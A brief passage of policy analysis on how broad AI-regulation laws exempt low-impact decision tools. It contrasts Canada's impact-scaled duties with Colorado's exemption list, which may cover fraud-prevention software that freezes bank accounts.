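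The objection is strongest for tools that barely affect the decision, such as one that highlights keywords in a CV. Every law with a wide test therefore needs some way to reduce or remove the duties on such tools. Canada scales the duties to the impact, while Colorado relies largely on a list of exempt technologies and activities. A list is easier for a small employer to apply, but it can exempt tools with significant effects. Colorado's list includes activities relating to fraud prevention, which probably covers software that freezes a customer's bank account.
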